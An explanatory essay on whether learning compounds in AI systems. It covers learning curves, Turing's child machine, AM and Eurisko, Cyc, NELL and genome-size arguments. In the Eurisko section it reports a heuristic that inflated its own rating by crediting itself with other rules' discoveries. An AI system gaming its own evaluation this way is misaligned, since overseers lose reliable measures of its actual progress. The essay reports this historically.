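# Bootstrapping general intelligence from a small seed, and whether knowledge compounds

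## What it means for knowledge to compound

In the study of learning systems, bootstrapping means using earlier learning to learn things that were previously out of reach or harder to learn. A child who can read learns history faster than one who cannot. Researchers in artificial intelligence have long asked whether a machine could develop in the same way from a small starting program to general intelligence, meaning competence across roughly the range of tasks that people can do. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that engineers build a program like a child's mind and then educate it. The seed is everything a learner has before its first experience, including its program, its built-in structure and any built-in knowledge.

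Knowledge compounds if earlier learning keeps reducing the data, computation or effort that later learning requires. The opposing expectation is diminishing returns, where each further unit of these resources brings a smaller gain on some stated measure, until progress nearly stops. People who hold these two expectations often have different quantities in mind. A learner may gain less and less from each extra example of one task while needing fewer resources to learn each new task than the last.

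### The learning curve

The usual picture of diminishing returns is a learning curve, which plots a learner's error against the amount of training data. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) gives the standard definition. The curve's value at n is the learner's average error on new examples after training on n random examples from the same source, averaged over many such training sets. The test examples must be new because a learner that merely stored its training set would make no mistakes on it but might be useless on other examples.

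Many measured curves fit a simple formula:

E(n) = E∞ + a·n^(−b)

Here E(n) is the error after n examples, and E∞ is the error that no amount of data removes. The remaining term, a·n^(−b), is the reducible error, where a determines its size and b determines how fast it shrinks. It follows a power law, so each doubling of the data cuts it by the same percentage. E∞ has several causes. Two patients with identical records may have different illnesses, in which case no number of records will make the diagnosis certain. Joel Hestness and colleagues identify wrongly labelled examples as another cause in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017).

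If b = 0.25, doubling the data multiplies the reducible error by 2^(−0.25), cutting it by about 16%, and halving that error takes 2^(1/0.25) = 16 times the data. If a = 1 and E∞ = 0.02, a learner with 10,000 examples has an error of 12%, of which 10 percentage points are reducible. It needs 150,000 more examples (160,000 in total) to bring those 10 points down to 5, and another 2.4 million (2.56 million in total) to reach 2.5.

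| Exponent b | Cut in reducible error when the data double | Data needed to halve the reducible error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 29% | 4 times |
| 0.25 | 16% | 16 times |
| 0.07 | 5% | about 20,000 times |

Hutter (2021) notes in *Learning Curve Theory* that theory for models of fixed, finite size typically gives exponents of 1/2 or 1. Deep networks, which have many layers of adjustable units, have tended to show smaller exponents. Hestness and colleagues measured values from 0.07 to 0.35. The formula is a good default, but it does not always hold. Viering and Loog report problems on which an exponential curve fits better, and some learners that get worse with more data.

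The curve flattens partly because the learner keeps meeting situations it already knows. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) models a learner that meets situations at random and, in the simplest version, masters each one the first time. With 100 equally common situations, the first hundred encounters raise the chance that the next situation is familiar to about 63%. The second hundred add 23 percentage points and the third hundred fewer than 9, even though the learner still masters each new situation the first time. Equally common situations produce an exponential curve, while a long tail of rare ones can produce a power law, because the rare cases take longer and longer to appear.

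Novikov concludes that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on the environment and only secondarily on the learner. This strong claim rests on a model without generalisation or transfer (how learning one task affects the difficulty of learning another). But if the claim is even partly right, a flattening curve on one task is poor evidence about whether knowledge compounds.

### Why some learners need less data

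Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. It depends heavily on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. For example, three points in a row fit a straight line, but they also fit infinitely many curves. A learner that prefers straight lines will predict the fourth point immediately, and it will be right or wrong depending on whether the true relationship is still linear there. Every learner needs some such preference, because data alone cannot distinguish between rules that fit equally well.

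A strong bias can help a learner do well with little data but limit its accuracy as the data grows. Naive Bayes, a simple classification method, assumes that features are independent within each class. Logistic regression does not make that assumption. Viering and Loog cite a comparison in which the learning curves of the two methods crossed on 7 of 15 datasets. Which of two learners is more sample-efficient can therefore depend on the target performance.

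The other large influence is representation, the features in which a learner describes its input. Suppose a learner must separate points inside a circle from points outside it. It needs many examples to learn the curved boundary from each point's two coordinates, but if it has the distance from the centre as a feature, it needs to find only one number, the radius. Some learners, such as decision trees, use the features their designers supply. A deep network builds its own features during training, and it can reuse them on later tasks that they suit. Much of the disagreement about compounding is over how often features learned for one task are useful for others.

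### Four questions in one word

"Compounding" runs together at least four questions:

1. What does more data add on one task?
2. Does the next task cost less because of the earlier ones?
3. Do kept results bring deeper achievements within reach?
4. Does the system get better at improving itself?

A learning curve addresses the question about one task, because it holds the task and the learner's starting point fixed. The other three questions allow the task, the stock of earlier results or the learner to change. For example, *Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning* (2022) predicts that someone who practises at constant difficulty, such as by playing cards against a fixed computer opponent, will reach a plateau. A player who reaches it can change the task by finding a stronger opponent.

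As a hypothetical example, if the first task takes 1,000 examples and each later task takes 20% fewer than the one before, the tenth takes 1,000 × 0.8^9, or about 134, and all ten take about 4,460 instead of 10,000. Returns can still diminish within each task, following the learning curve worked out above. With b = 0.25, reaching a reducible error of ε takes (a/ε)^4 examples, so a needs to be only about 5.4% smaller than on the previous task to cut the number of examples by 20%.

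That example makes a demanding assumption, which is that every task reduces the examples needed for the next by another 20%. If the first task made all later ones need 20% fewer examples and there were no further reductions, the ten tasks would take 8,200 examples, which would be transfer without compounding. Tasks also tend to get harder as a learner advances, so a learner that needs the same number of examples for each new task may still be making a good deal of progress.

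*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) offers a way to describe that case. Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, measures the work a system must do to produce a result, for example in computing steps. The depth of a result is the least work needed to produce it when the system gets hardly more information than the shortest description of an acceptable answer contains. A history shows *cumulative deepening* if each achievement is deeper than the one before, measured from the original starting point, and takes less work than it would without the products of earlier stages.

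His worked example is a machine that reads a growing string of zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones is odd or even. Starting afresh, the machine needs n + 1 units of work for a string of n digits. If it has kept its last answer and its place in the string, it needs 2. Over N tasks the totals are N(N + 3)/2 without the kept results and 2N with them, which for a hundred tasks means 5,150 units against 200. Even with the kept results, though, each new task takes as much work as the one before. For the work per task to fall, the saving from inherited products would have to grow by more than the work of starting afresh, and here both grow by one unit per stage. Kept results can thus extend what a system can do without reducing the work its next step takes. The example separates these two questions, but keeping a running tally is very different from learning, so it doesn't show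 how real learners behave.

Sunehag sets a stricter test for self-improvement. *Positive recursive gain* requires a system to help produce a successor that is better at improving, meaning that it makes a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one within the same limits on work and information. *Recursive improvement* is positive recursive gain repeated over successive generations, with the same evaluator, system boundary and rule for counting work throughout. A successor that only reaches an old score with half the work does not pass, since the next advance may be as hard as before. The work needed for a fixed size of improvement also cannot keep falling indefinitely. If the improvement takes w steps at the start and each generation saves at least one, the number of steps can fall at most w − 1 times, after which the improvements have to get larger.

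Progress can also speed up without passing this test, because more contributors, shared tools and faster machines may raise the pace even as each advance takes more total work. When AI agents take over coding and experiments, each advance can require fewer human hours but more computation, and it takes less calendar time if human hours were the bottleneck.

Early evidence on repeated improvement is mixed at best. In *CoEvoBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can keep improving AI agent systems, the first new version typically accounted for about three quarters of the total gain. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats the larger question as whether the feedback from AI that does AI research is strong enough to outweigh the depletion of easier gains. If it is, the curve for a single task could change as well, since automated researchers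 might design a far more sample-efficient learner, as Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* envisages.

### The choice of measure

Whether returns diminish depends on what one plots, and the phrase "diminishing returns" is itself ambiguous. The essayist Gwern Branwen observes in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that people discussing the growth of AI models use it to mean results worse than the known power law predicts, although a power law with a small exponent already has steeply diminishing returns in the ordinary sense.

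Small gains in accuracy can look large when the measure is the length of task a system can finish. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task of many steps in which any single error is fatal. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the system completes a task of H steps with probability s when

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, a task can be about 69 steps long and still have an even chance of success. At 99.5% it can be 138 steps long, and at 99.75% it can be 277. The length doubles each time, even though the first gain in accuracy is half a percentage point and the second is only a quarter.

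This supports compounding less than it may seem to. For small errors, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error per step. If that error follows the learning curve with b = 0.25 and no floor, doubling the task length still takes 16 times the data. Task length then grows exponentially over time only while developers keep multiplying the data at a steady rate. A floor would limit task length however much data they used. With an irreducible error of 0.1% per step, H can't exceed about 693 steps. Real systems can correct some of their mistakes, which the formula rules out, but they can also become less accurate as they go. When Sinha and colleagues had language models keep a running total, larger models lasted longer, but models without step-by-step reasoning made more errors once their context contained their own earlier errors.

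Economic value may grow at a different rate from accuracy. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) calculates from measurements published in 2020 that halving a language model's prediction error took about a million times as much computation, but it allows that financial returns could grow much faster than accuracy. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further in *Three Observations* in February 2025, claiming that intelligence grows roughly as the logarithm of the resources spent, but that its value grows faster than exponentially with intelligence. Altman's company sells such models, and his claim about value is the one that most needs evidence. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4.5 model even though its technical gains matched the expected trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this case as a warning against inferring value from technical scores.

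*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) directly measures how language models' training computation affects professional work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, either unaided or with one of 13 models. Ten times the training computation cut the time per task by 6.3%. At that rate, halving the time would take between ten and eleven tenfold increases. This probably understates what the models could do, because participants had only a chat window and few tools. The quality of the work rose with training computation when the models worked alone, but stayed flat across model generations when people worked with them. Merali suspects that the users were settling for work that was good enough.

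## Turing's child machine and the programs that stopped improving

### Programming a child's mind

Turing (1950) began his case for a child machine by estimating the labour of programming an adult mind directly. He thought a program that could pass for a person in typed conversation would need at most about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate would need roughly fifty years, provided they threw nothing away. The quicker method was to program a child's mind and then teach it, which he expected to take about as much work as teaching a human child. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, estimates that this would take less than 1% of the labour, because it requires part of one adult's time for twenty years instead of 3,000 person-years of programming.

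The saving depends on a small seed. Turing pictured the child's brain as a new notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped the mechanism would be easy to program. He had no evidence for this, and he also considered a much larger seed with a complete system of logical inference. Either way, he did not expect the first attempt to succeed. The builder would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and try another design. This resembles evolution, but it should be faster because a builder who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy.

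Turing also saw that the teaching method would limit the speed of learning. A pupil that receives only rewards and punishments gets at most one bit of information from each. Picking one word out of a vocabulary of 1,000 takes about ten such signals, so a 200-word poem would take about 2,000. Turing's remedy was a form of bootstrapping, in which the machine would first learn a symbolic language that the teacher could then use to tell it things.

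Turing compared ideas entering a mind to neutrons entering an atomic pile. In a small pile, the disturbance a neutron causes dies away, but in a large enough pile it grows. He suggested that most human minds are like the small pile, because an idea from outside leads on average to less than one further idea, while a few minds turn one idea into a whole theory. If each idea leads to 0.9 others on average, one idea produces ten in all, counting itself. At 0.99 the total is a hundred, and above 1 the expected number has no limit. A small change in the average can therefore determine whether a mind stalls or keeps producing ideas. Turing asked whether a machine could be made to exceed an average of 1, and admitted that he had no convincing argument that it could.

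Researchers in developmental AI still follow Turing's plan fairly literally, building systems that start with a few innate abilities and learn more by acting in the world and interacting with people. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (Stefik and Price, 2024) reports that these systems had not yet passed the abilities of infants. They lacked skills such as speech and reading, without which a learner can't pick up most of what people know.

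### The bootstrap fallacy

According to Hall, in the half-century after Turing's paper, program after program improved itself somewhat and then stalled at a disappointingly low level. This led many researchers to dismiss the idea of a machine that improves itself without bound as the *bootstrap fallacy*. Hall accepts that many particular programs hit such a limit but asks whether every possible program must. He calls the ability to keep improving without limit *universality*. A machine could match human intelligence and still lack universality, because people might be able to build their equal but nothing better. A faster computer doesn't provide it either, since the same program would only do the same things sooner.

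One argument against universality is that no known creature is universal, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who thinks a machine could be. Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but each species has a clear limit, and chimpanzees will never build even a chimp-level AI however long they work at it. People also learn language and much else in set phases, and they don't show runaway improvement as adults. The point about the burden of proof is fair, but the limits of animals are weak evidence about the limits of a program, because a program can in principle rewrite any part of itself and animals can't redesign their own brains.

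The argument from failed programs is more relevant to the question. Hall says that early systems that learned from experience did so only within an area their designers had marked out, while general systems "learned" only when someone programmed them. The Advice Taker, which John McCarthy proposed in 1958, inspired much work on logic and planning but never showed the general learning ability that was its purpose. Hall adds that automatic programming, the attempt to make programs write programs, had almost disappeared as a field. He predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so this part of the argument no longer holds.

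A failed program can show that its own design wasn't enough, and a good diagnosis of the failure may apply to similar designs, but the failure can't establish a limit on all possible programs. A long run of failures suggests that the problem is hard, and it is stronger evidence if the attempts differ from one another. The early attempts had a lot in common, including slow computers, little data and handwritten rules.

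The argument from inductive bias is that any learner fast enough to be useful, whatever its program, must be limited in scope. The strong bias that makes learning fast also narrows it, and can leave the learner stuck where no small change is an improvement. This argument works well against a learner whose bias never changes. Hall replies that people acquire part of their bias through experience, and that a community can try many biases until one fits some part of reality. His reply is incomplete, because the process that selects a new bias has its own bias. That may matter little in practice, since a learner only has to cope with the world it lives in, not every logically possible world.

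Hall, by contrast, argues that evolution faced the same difficulty as a self-improving program and did not stall. Each new structure gives a search more parts to combine and so more possibilities to search, which on this argument should have stopped evolution at single-celled life. Hall infers that some technique keeps reducing the search as complexity grows, and that programmers might be able to copy it. Evolution does show that variation and selection needn't stop early, but it is poor evidence that improvements became easier to find. Evolution had billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, and the environment tested each variant without anyone having to design the test.

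Hall next argues from human uniqueness. Chimpanzees are close genetic relatives of humans, yet there are only about 100,000 of them, about as many as the humans born every eight hours. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than those of modern humans and, on Hall's account, kept much the same technology for 100,000 years, although he warns that his source was out of date. He thinks such a large difference needs a qualitative explanation, and that a general, unlimited learning ability fits. But a smaller change could have had the same effect. In Turing's picture of ideas producing further ideas, a rise from 0.95 to 1.05 further ideas per idea would be enough. Language might have caused that rise by letting people pass on their discoveries. Humans could then have become far more capable than chimpanzees even if their learning ability was limited.

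Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing example. A scientist has a limited memory, may become set in old ways, and eventually dies, but the community keeps the results and replaces theories that fail. Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn. Anyone who could build one machine with human-level intelligence could build a community of them, so on this view universality doesn't require any individual machine to exceed the human level.

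Science is good evidence that building on earlier results makes deeper achievements possible, but not that each advance takes less work, because the number of scientists and the quality of their instruments also grew. Science also constantly takes in new observations, so it isn't an example of a mind improving by thought alone. Hall concludes that universality is possible but expects it to arrive slowly, because machines would first have to reach the level of research scientists and then form a community.

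### AM and Eurisko

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM and Eurisko, the programs people most often cite as examples of the bootstrap fallacy. Hall nevertheless thinks they came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted. AM appeared in 1976 and explored elementary mathematics, starting from concepts of finite set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb for choosing what to try and judging the results. Lenat's paper *EURISKO* explains how AM worked and why it stopped improving.

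AM stored each concept with a short program, in the language Lisp, that tested whether an object was an example of it. For the concept "set of sets", the test for an object s was, in simplified form:

(AND (Set s) (EVERY s Set))

This means that s is a set and that every member of s is a set. When a heuristic called for a more general version of the concept, AM could make one by changing a piece of the program, for instance by putting List in place of Set:

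(AND (List s) (EVERY s List))

The new program tests for lists of lists. AM recorded it as the definition of a new concept and might later look for examples of the concept and regularities among them. Other heuristics rated how interesting and useful the results were, and AM could then modify the new concepts in turn.

AM got from sets to arithmetic by this route. Lenat came to attach little significance to that, because AM's starting concepts already included the *bag*, a collection in which repeats count. A bag is the natural way to represent the inputs of addition, where 3 + 3 uses the same number twice, so some of the discovery was already in the seed.

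Lenat first attributed AM's decline to its inability to find new heuristics for the fields it opened up. His later explanation was that AM searched among short Lisp programs. Many useful mathematical ideas are short Lisp programs, so a small change often gave something meaningful. As AM combined concepts, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and similar changes rarely produced anything useful. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown therefore stress the role of representation. AM could add concepts but could not change the language in which it stated them. Each discovery was longer than the ones before it and harder to build on, so AM's knowledge did not compound.

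Eurisko was meant to find new heuristics as well as new concepts. Lenat first let AM's heuristics modify one another, and the results were terrible. Each heuristic had a condition and an action, some of which ran to more than a page of Lisp. Over six years Lenat divided the heuristics into many small parts, each with a fixed purpose, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Modifying the heuristics then began to produce useful new ones. Eurisko could also extend its own representation somewhat by defining new kinds of part, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

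In one case, Eurisko did learn something about how to learn. A heuristic had worked many times, so another heuristic prompted Eurisko to generalise it by replacing an AND in its conditions with an OR. Eurisko considered the new version much more often than the original but found it relevant no more often, so it deleted the new version and kept a new rule against that kind of change.

Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game whose players design fleets of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. It spent about 1,300 hours of computing time running simulated battles and turning the results into design rules. Its fleet won the national tournament in 1981 with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, while most entrants brought about 20 large ships. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of the old designs useless, but most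 of Eurisko's general heuristics about the game still applied. One of them, which recommended nearly extreme designs, helped produce a very different fleet that won again. This is a narrow example of earlier learning helping with a new task.

The wins are weaker evidence of self-improvement than they appear. Lenat looked through the runs every morning, removed heuristics that seemed wrong and rewarded good ones, and he credited the victory 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko. Eurisko mostly found loopholes in the rules. It did less well in mathematics, where about 500 hours of running produced 200 interesting concepts. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

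Whenever Eurisko modified the code that controlled its own operation, it introduced a bug. One new heuristic quickly got nearly the highest possible rating, and Lenat found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture. A system that can edit the procedure for judging it may raise its score without getting any better. Lenat eventually had to put a small body of code where the program could not modify it.

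*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) observed that the automated super-mathematicians that AM seemed to promise had not appeared. Powerful AI mathematicians have since arrived, but they are deep networks, not programs that mutate short Lisp definitions. It is uncertain how far Lenat's own programs could have gone. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) notes that he never let the system run for a sustained period because he judged that it would soon reach a plateau, so the field's most famous plateau is partly his own forecast, though a well-informed one.

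### Cyc and the case for a large seed

Lenat's experience led him away from Turing's small seed. Eurisko had learned only crude models of its users, and Lenat wrote that this did not surprise him because the program had no deep model of how people use computers. In 1987 he and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of programs that apply specialists' knowledge, argued that a learner picks up new things close to what it already knows, so a program that knows almost nothing will learn slowly and soon stop. They proposed entering a very large body of knowledge by hand and expected serious learning only afterwards.

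Lenat and Feigenbaum's explanation was the last of three successive explanations that Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, discussed for why AM and Eurisko stopped improving. He complained that nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to understand why AM succeeded and failed. Without them, it was hard to tell whether AM lacked heuristics, a flexible representation or background knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum's explanation was plausible, but a great deal of work came to depend on it.

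Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas. Its staff wrote down everyday knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because readers already have it, such as the fact that dead people stay dead. They used a logical language so that a program could draw conclusions from the entries. Lenat hoped that in the mid-1990s Cyc would have enough knowledge to learn the rest mainly by reading, but this didn't happen. The project became a company, Cycorp, in 1994 and found commercial and government customers. By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc held tens of millions of statements, but it had not become a general intelligence that educated itself.

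Cyc does not refute the thesis that a learner needs a large seed, because the thesis's supporters can always say that the threshold is higher or that the knowledge was in the wrong form. A fair test would have required Lenat to fix the threshold in advance. Language models are stronger evidence against the thesis, because they acquire broad knowledge from text without a hand-entered stock of facts. Stefik and Price, who are critical of such models, agree that deep learning succeeded where manual methods could not. Someone defending Lenat could reply that the models still need an enormous body of human knowledge, which has merely moved from the seed to the training data. That reply has some merit, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that people must enter the knowledge by hand.

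### NELL, a program that learned from the web

NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, was an attempt at something like the stage that Cyc never reached. Tom Mitchell's team at Carnegie Mellon University started it in January 2010 and had it read the web day and night. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) reports that NELL collected more than 242,000 statements, called "beliefs", in its first 67 days.

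This version began with 123 categories, such as cities and scientists, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays for which team. People supplied 10 to 15 examples of each. One component learned phrases that tend to surround members of a category, so that "cup of aromatic" suggests a drink. Another learned from lists and tables on web pages, and a third from features of the words themselves. A fourth looked for rules, for example that athletes play in the same league as their team. NELL accepted a candidate fact if one component gave it a confidence above 90% or if several proposed it, and then retrained the components on the enlarged collection.

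The phrase component counted the learned phrases that matched a candidate and assigned it a probability of 1 − 0.5^c for c matches. Four matches gave 94%, which was enough for acceptance. The formula treats each match as independent evidence, which is wrong when several of the phrases come from the same false belief.

Carlson and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 new beliefs from each third of the run. Multiplying the share that was correct by the number of new beliefs gives rough totals:

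| Rounds of learning | New beliefs | Share correct in sample | Correct beliefs added | False beliefs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | about 79,700 | about 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | about 55,300 | about 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | about 43,400 | about 32,700 |

The number of new beliefs fell by only 14% between the first third and the last, but the number of correct ones fell by nearly half, partly because the easiest facts came first and partly because mistakes led to further mistakes. Mitchell described one such "avalanche of mistakes" to the New York Times, in a report that Moral Machines (2010) reposted. NELL classed "Internet cookies" as baked goods after reading sentences such as "I deleted my Internet cookies". When it then read "I deleted my files", it classed files as baked goods too.

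Agreement between NELL's components was supposed to prevent such errors. But the phrase component had learned from "cookies" that "are enabled in" follows the names of baked goods, so it proposed "persistent cookies" as a baked good. The component that looked at the words themselves rated anything ending in "cookies" highly. Each seemed to confirm the other, and NELL accepted the phrase. At that stage, NELL never withdrew a belief it had accepted. According to Carnegie Mellon's *NELL*, the team began to spend a few minutes every two weeks finding and correcting errors.

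By July 2017 NELL held about 117 million beliefs, 3.81 million of them with high confidence. To test whether its reading had improved, Mitchell and colleagues trained NELL on 12 snapshots of its collection of beliefs, taken between 2010 and 2016, and had people mark about 11,000 of the resulting predictions. Accuracy on the most confident predictions rose over the years. The decline in 2010 is consistent with this, because the earlier test covered only newly accepted beliefs, which get harder to find. For example, NELL started with common emotions such as "gladness" and later added "cavilingness" and some phrases that weren't emotions.

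People also contributed to NELL's improvement. They sent in 85,088 corrections over the first 802 rounds, and the designers introduced harder kinds of task by hand once the easier ones were going well. NELL could propose new relations, but people filtered the proposals before 62 of them entered its collection. Its method for finding noun phrases stayed fixed. It also had little ability to detect a lack of progress, so it kept looking for countries for a year without finding any useful new ones.

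A more basic difficulty is that NELL could check whether its beliefs agreed with one another but not whether they were true. Mitchell and colleagues offer a partial remedy. If three classifiers answer the same yes-or-no questions, do better than chance and make independent errors, how often each pair agrees determines how accurate each one is. Two classifiers with accuracies p and q agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If every pair agrees 82% of the time, each classifier must be right 90% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

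The errors of NELL's components were not fully independent, but a version of the method that relaxed the independence assumption gave estimates within 0.01 of the true accuracy on average across 15 categories. In 2018 the team had not yet built it into NELL. NELL still assigned high confidence to the belief that phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", were positions in a sports team, and it had no easy way to detect that most of them weren't. Today's models that train on their own output have the same problem unless something outside them checks the answers.

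## What the human genome and human learning show

Programs like NELL stalled, but people reach general intelligence from a small seed. Everyone starts as a single cell, and most grow into adults who can read, argue and do arithmetic. The size of the human seed is therefore an upper limit on how large a seed has to be, and most of that seed can be measured.

### The size of the human seed

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and carries at most 2 bits, so the genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Even if the entire genome described synapses, it would have about one bit for every 16,000 of them.

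A full list of the brain's connections would need far more information than the genome can hold. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculates that specifying one target among 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, not counting the strength of the connection. For 100 trillion synapses that comes to 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. *Lost in translation* uses a deliberately low estimate of one bit per synapse, and the total is still about 16,000 times what the genome can hold.

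The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the same comparison with AI models in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He puts the genome at 3GB and the largest models at terabytes, and concludes that evolution can't have given people the equivalent of a trained network. His genome figure is four times too large because it counts each base pair as a whole byte, but correcting it strengthens his argument.

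The main argument for a small seed is that the genome is too small to list the connection strengths of an adult brain, so most of the information in them must come from elsewhere, most obviously from experience. The difference in size doesn't quite prove this, because a short description can specify a huge structure if the structure is regular. Zador's example is a grid of any number of neurons, wired by the single rule that each connects to its four nearest neighbours. The content of adult knowledge is better evidence. Nobody inherits French or the rules of chess, and writing is only about 5,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to prepare brains for it.

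The seed also includes the egg cell. *The Genomic Code* (2024) describes the genome as a compressed model of the organism, which evolution encoded and each new individual decodes as it develops. Decoding it requires a working egg cell, which the 775 megabytes don't include, but the cell is unlikely to contain much knowledge of the world.

### Innate behaviour and compressed wiring

Zador draws a different conclusion from the same numbers, arguing that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, in the form of rules for wiring the brain. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. No learning algorithm could produce these behaviours so quickly from so little experience.

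He also makes an evolutionary argument for this. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If both end up equally good, the first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive that month. Learning is worth the delay only when it leads to a better final result, for example because the fruit trees are in a different place for each generation. Innate ability and learning often work together. A young rat forms a map of its surroundings the first time it leaves the nest, so its ability to learn the layout of a place is innate.

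People spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal, as Zador acknowledges, so spiders and colts are better evidence of what a genome can do than of where human knowledge comes from. They do show that a seed of less than a gigabyte can contain a great deal of innate ability.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea of compressed wiring with two artificial networks. The larger one, which stood for a brain, had 636,010 adjustable numbers and was used to recognise handwritten digits. The smaller one, which stood for a genome, had 1,973. Each neuron in the large network had a ten-digit binary label. Given the labels of two neurons, the small network returned the strength of the connection between them.

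The researchers trained the two networks in alternation. The large network trained on digits for a while, and the small one then learned to reproduce the resulting connection strengths as closely as it could. That approximation became the large network's starting point for the next round. After 500 rounds, a large network built entirely from the small one recognised 94% of new digits before any training of its own. Guessing would get 10% right, and a fully trained network about 98%. When the researchers shrank the genome further, to 613 numbers, the score was still 79%. On a harder task with small colour photographs, a network built from a genome 92 times smaller than itself scored 76% before training, compared with 89% after full training.

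On the photographs, the network grown from the compressed seed improved along the same curve as a network that began with random connections, but it started further up. The seed let it skip the early training, but later improvements still took as much training as they would have without it.

Results on new tasks were mixed. A genome from the digit task slightly slowed learning to recognise clothing. With a genome from the photographs, a network needed only one pass through the data to learn to read house numbers, down from about 20, which was as good as copying all 1.4 million connection strengths. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, which responds to simple visual features, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes and the direct copy took 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers was worse than starting from nothing. Compression seems to help when it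 keeps features that many tasks share, but it can't create such features if the original task didn't require them.

These experiments make Zador's proposal plausible, though they differ greatly from biology. The digit network shrank 322-fold, while a human brain would need a factor of many thousands. The large network's learning also went directly back into its genome, which can't happen in animals. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the method to recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves. Networks with compressed wiring solved equally hard tasks more efficiently than directly trained ones, and their advantage grew with the difficulty of the task.

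### A small seed can be hard to find

The human case proves that a small seed exists, but not how much work it would take to find another. The human seed may be like a twenty-character password, which is short but can't feasibly be guessed by trying every combination. It came out of hundreds of millions of years of selection among what Zador calls "countless quadrillions of individuals".

Engineers have some advantages over evolution. Turing pointed out that a builder can diagnose a design's weaknesses, and Zador expects artificial evolution to be much faster than natural evolution. An artificial seed also need not be as small as the human genome. Genomes can be much larger even in nature, and one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours. But Zador suggests that a small genome may help, by favouring general wiring rules over specialised ones.

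The last stage in the evolution of human intelligence seems to have been quick. The basic organisation of the neocortex, which supports much of human intelligence, was in place about 100 million years ago, but modern humans are only a few hundred thousand years old. Zador sees no evidence that human brains use any principle absent from a mouse's. He inferred in 2019 that matching a mouse would be the hard part for AI and that language and reasoning might then come fairly easily. But machines became fluent in language while robots still lacked a mouse's control of its body, so the order in which abilities evolved is a poor guide to how hard they are to engineer.

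### How children learn to count

A small seed doesn't by itself imply that knowledge compounds, because a child might learn ten thousand things separately, with none making the others easier to learn. Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, has given the best-known account of how some concepts help to build others. Her main example in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) is number.

On Carey's account, infants start with two systems for number. One keeps exact track of up to three or four objects, and the other roughly estimates larger quantities. Neither can represent exactly seven. Toddlers then memorise "one, two, three, four" without knowing what most of the words mean. A child at this stage who is asked for one toy fish will hand over one, but will grab a handful for any other number. Over many months the child works out "two" and then "three". Finally the child notices that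 moving one word along the list goes with adding one object, and applies this to the rest of the list. The words that began as empty placeholders now have meanings, and the child can think about exactly seven for the first time.

If Carey is right, this is bootstrapping in the strict sense, because the new concept could not be expressed in terms of the old ones. It also follows the pattern of compounding, since children take a long time to learn the first three number words and then learn the others more or less together.

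Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield objected in *Giving the Boot to the Bootstrap* (2006) that the crucial step assumes what it is supposed to explain. A child who knows how "one", "two" and "three" work has evidence that fits many number systems. Numbers might run in a circle, like the hours on a clock, so after some point the next word means one again. To rule that out, the child must already know that the sequence never loops back, which is a large part of knowing what the whole numbers are.

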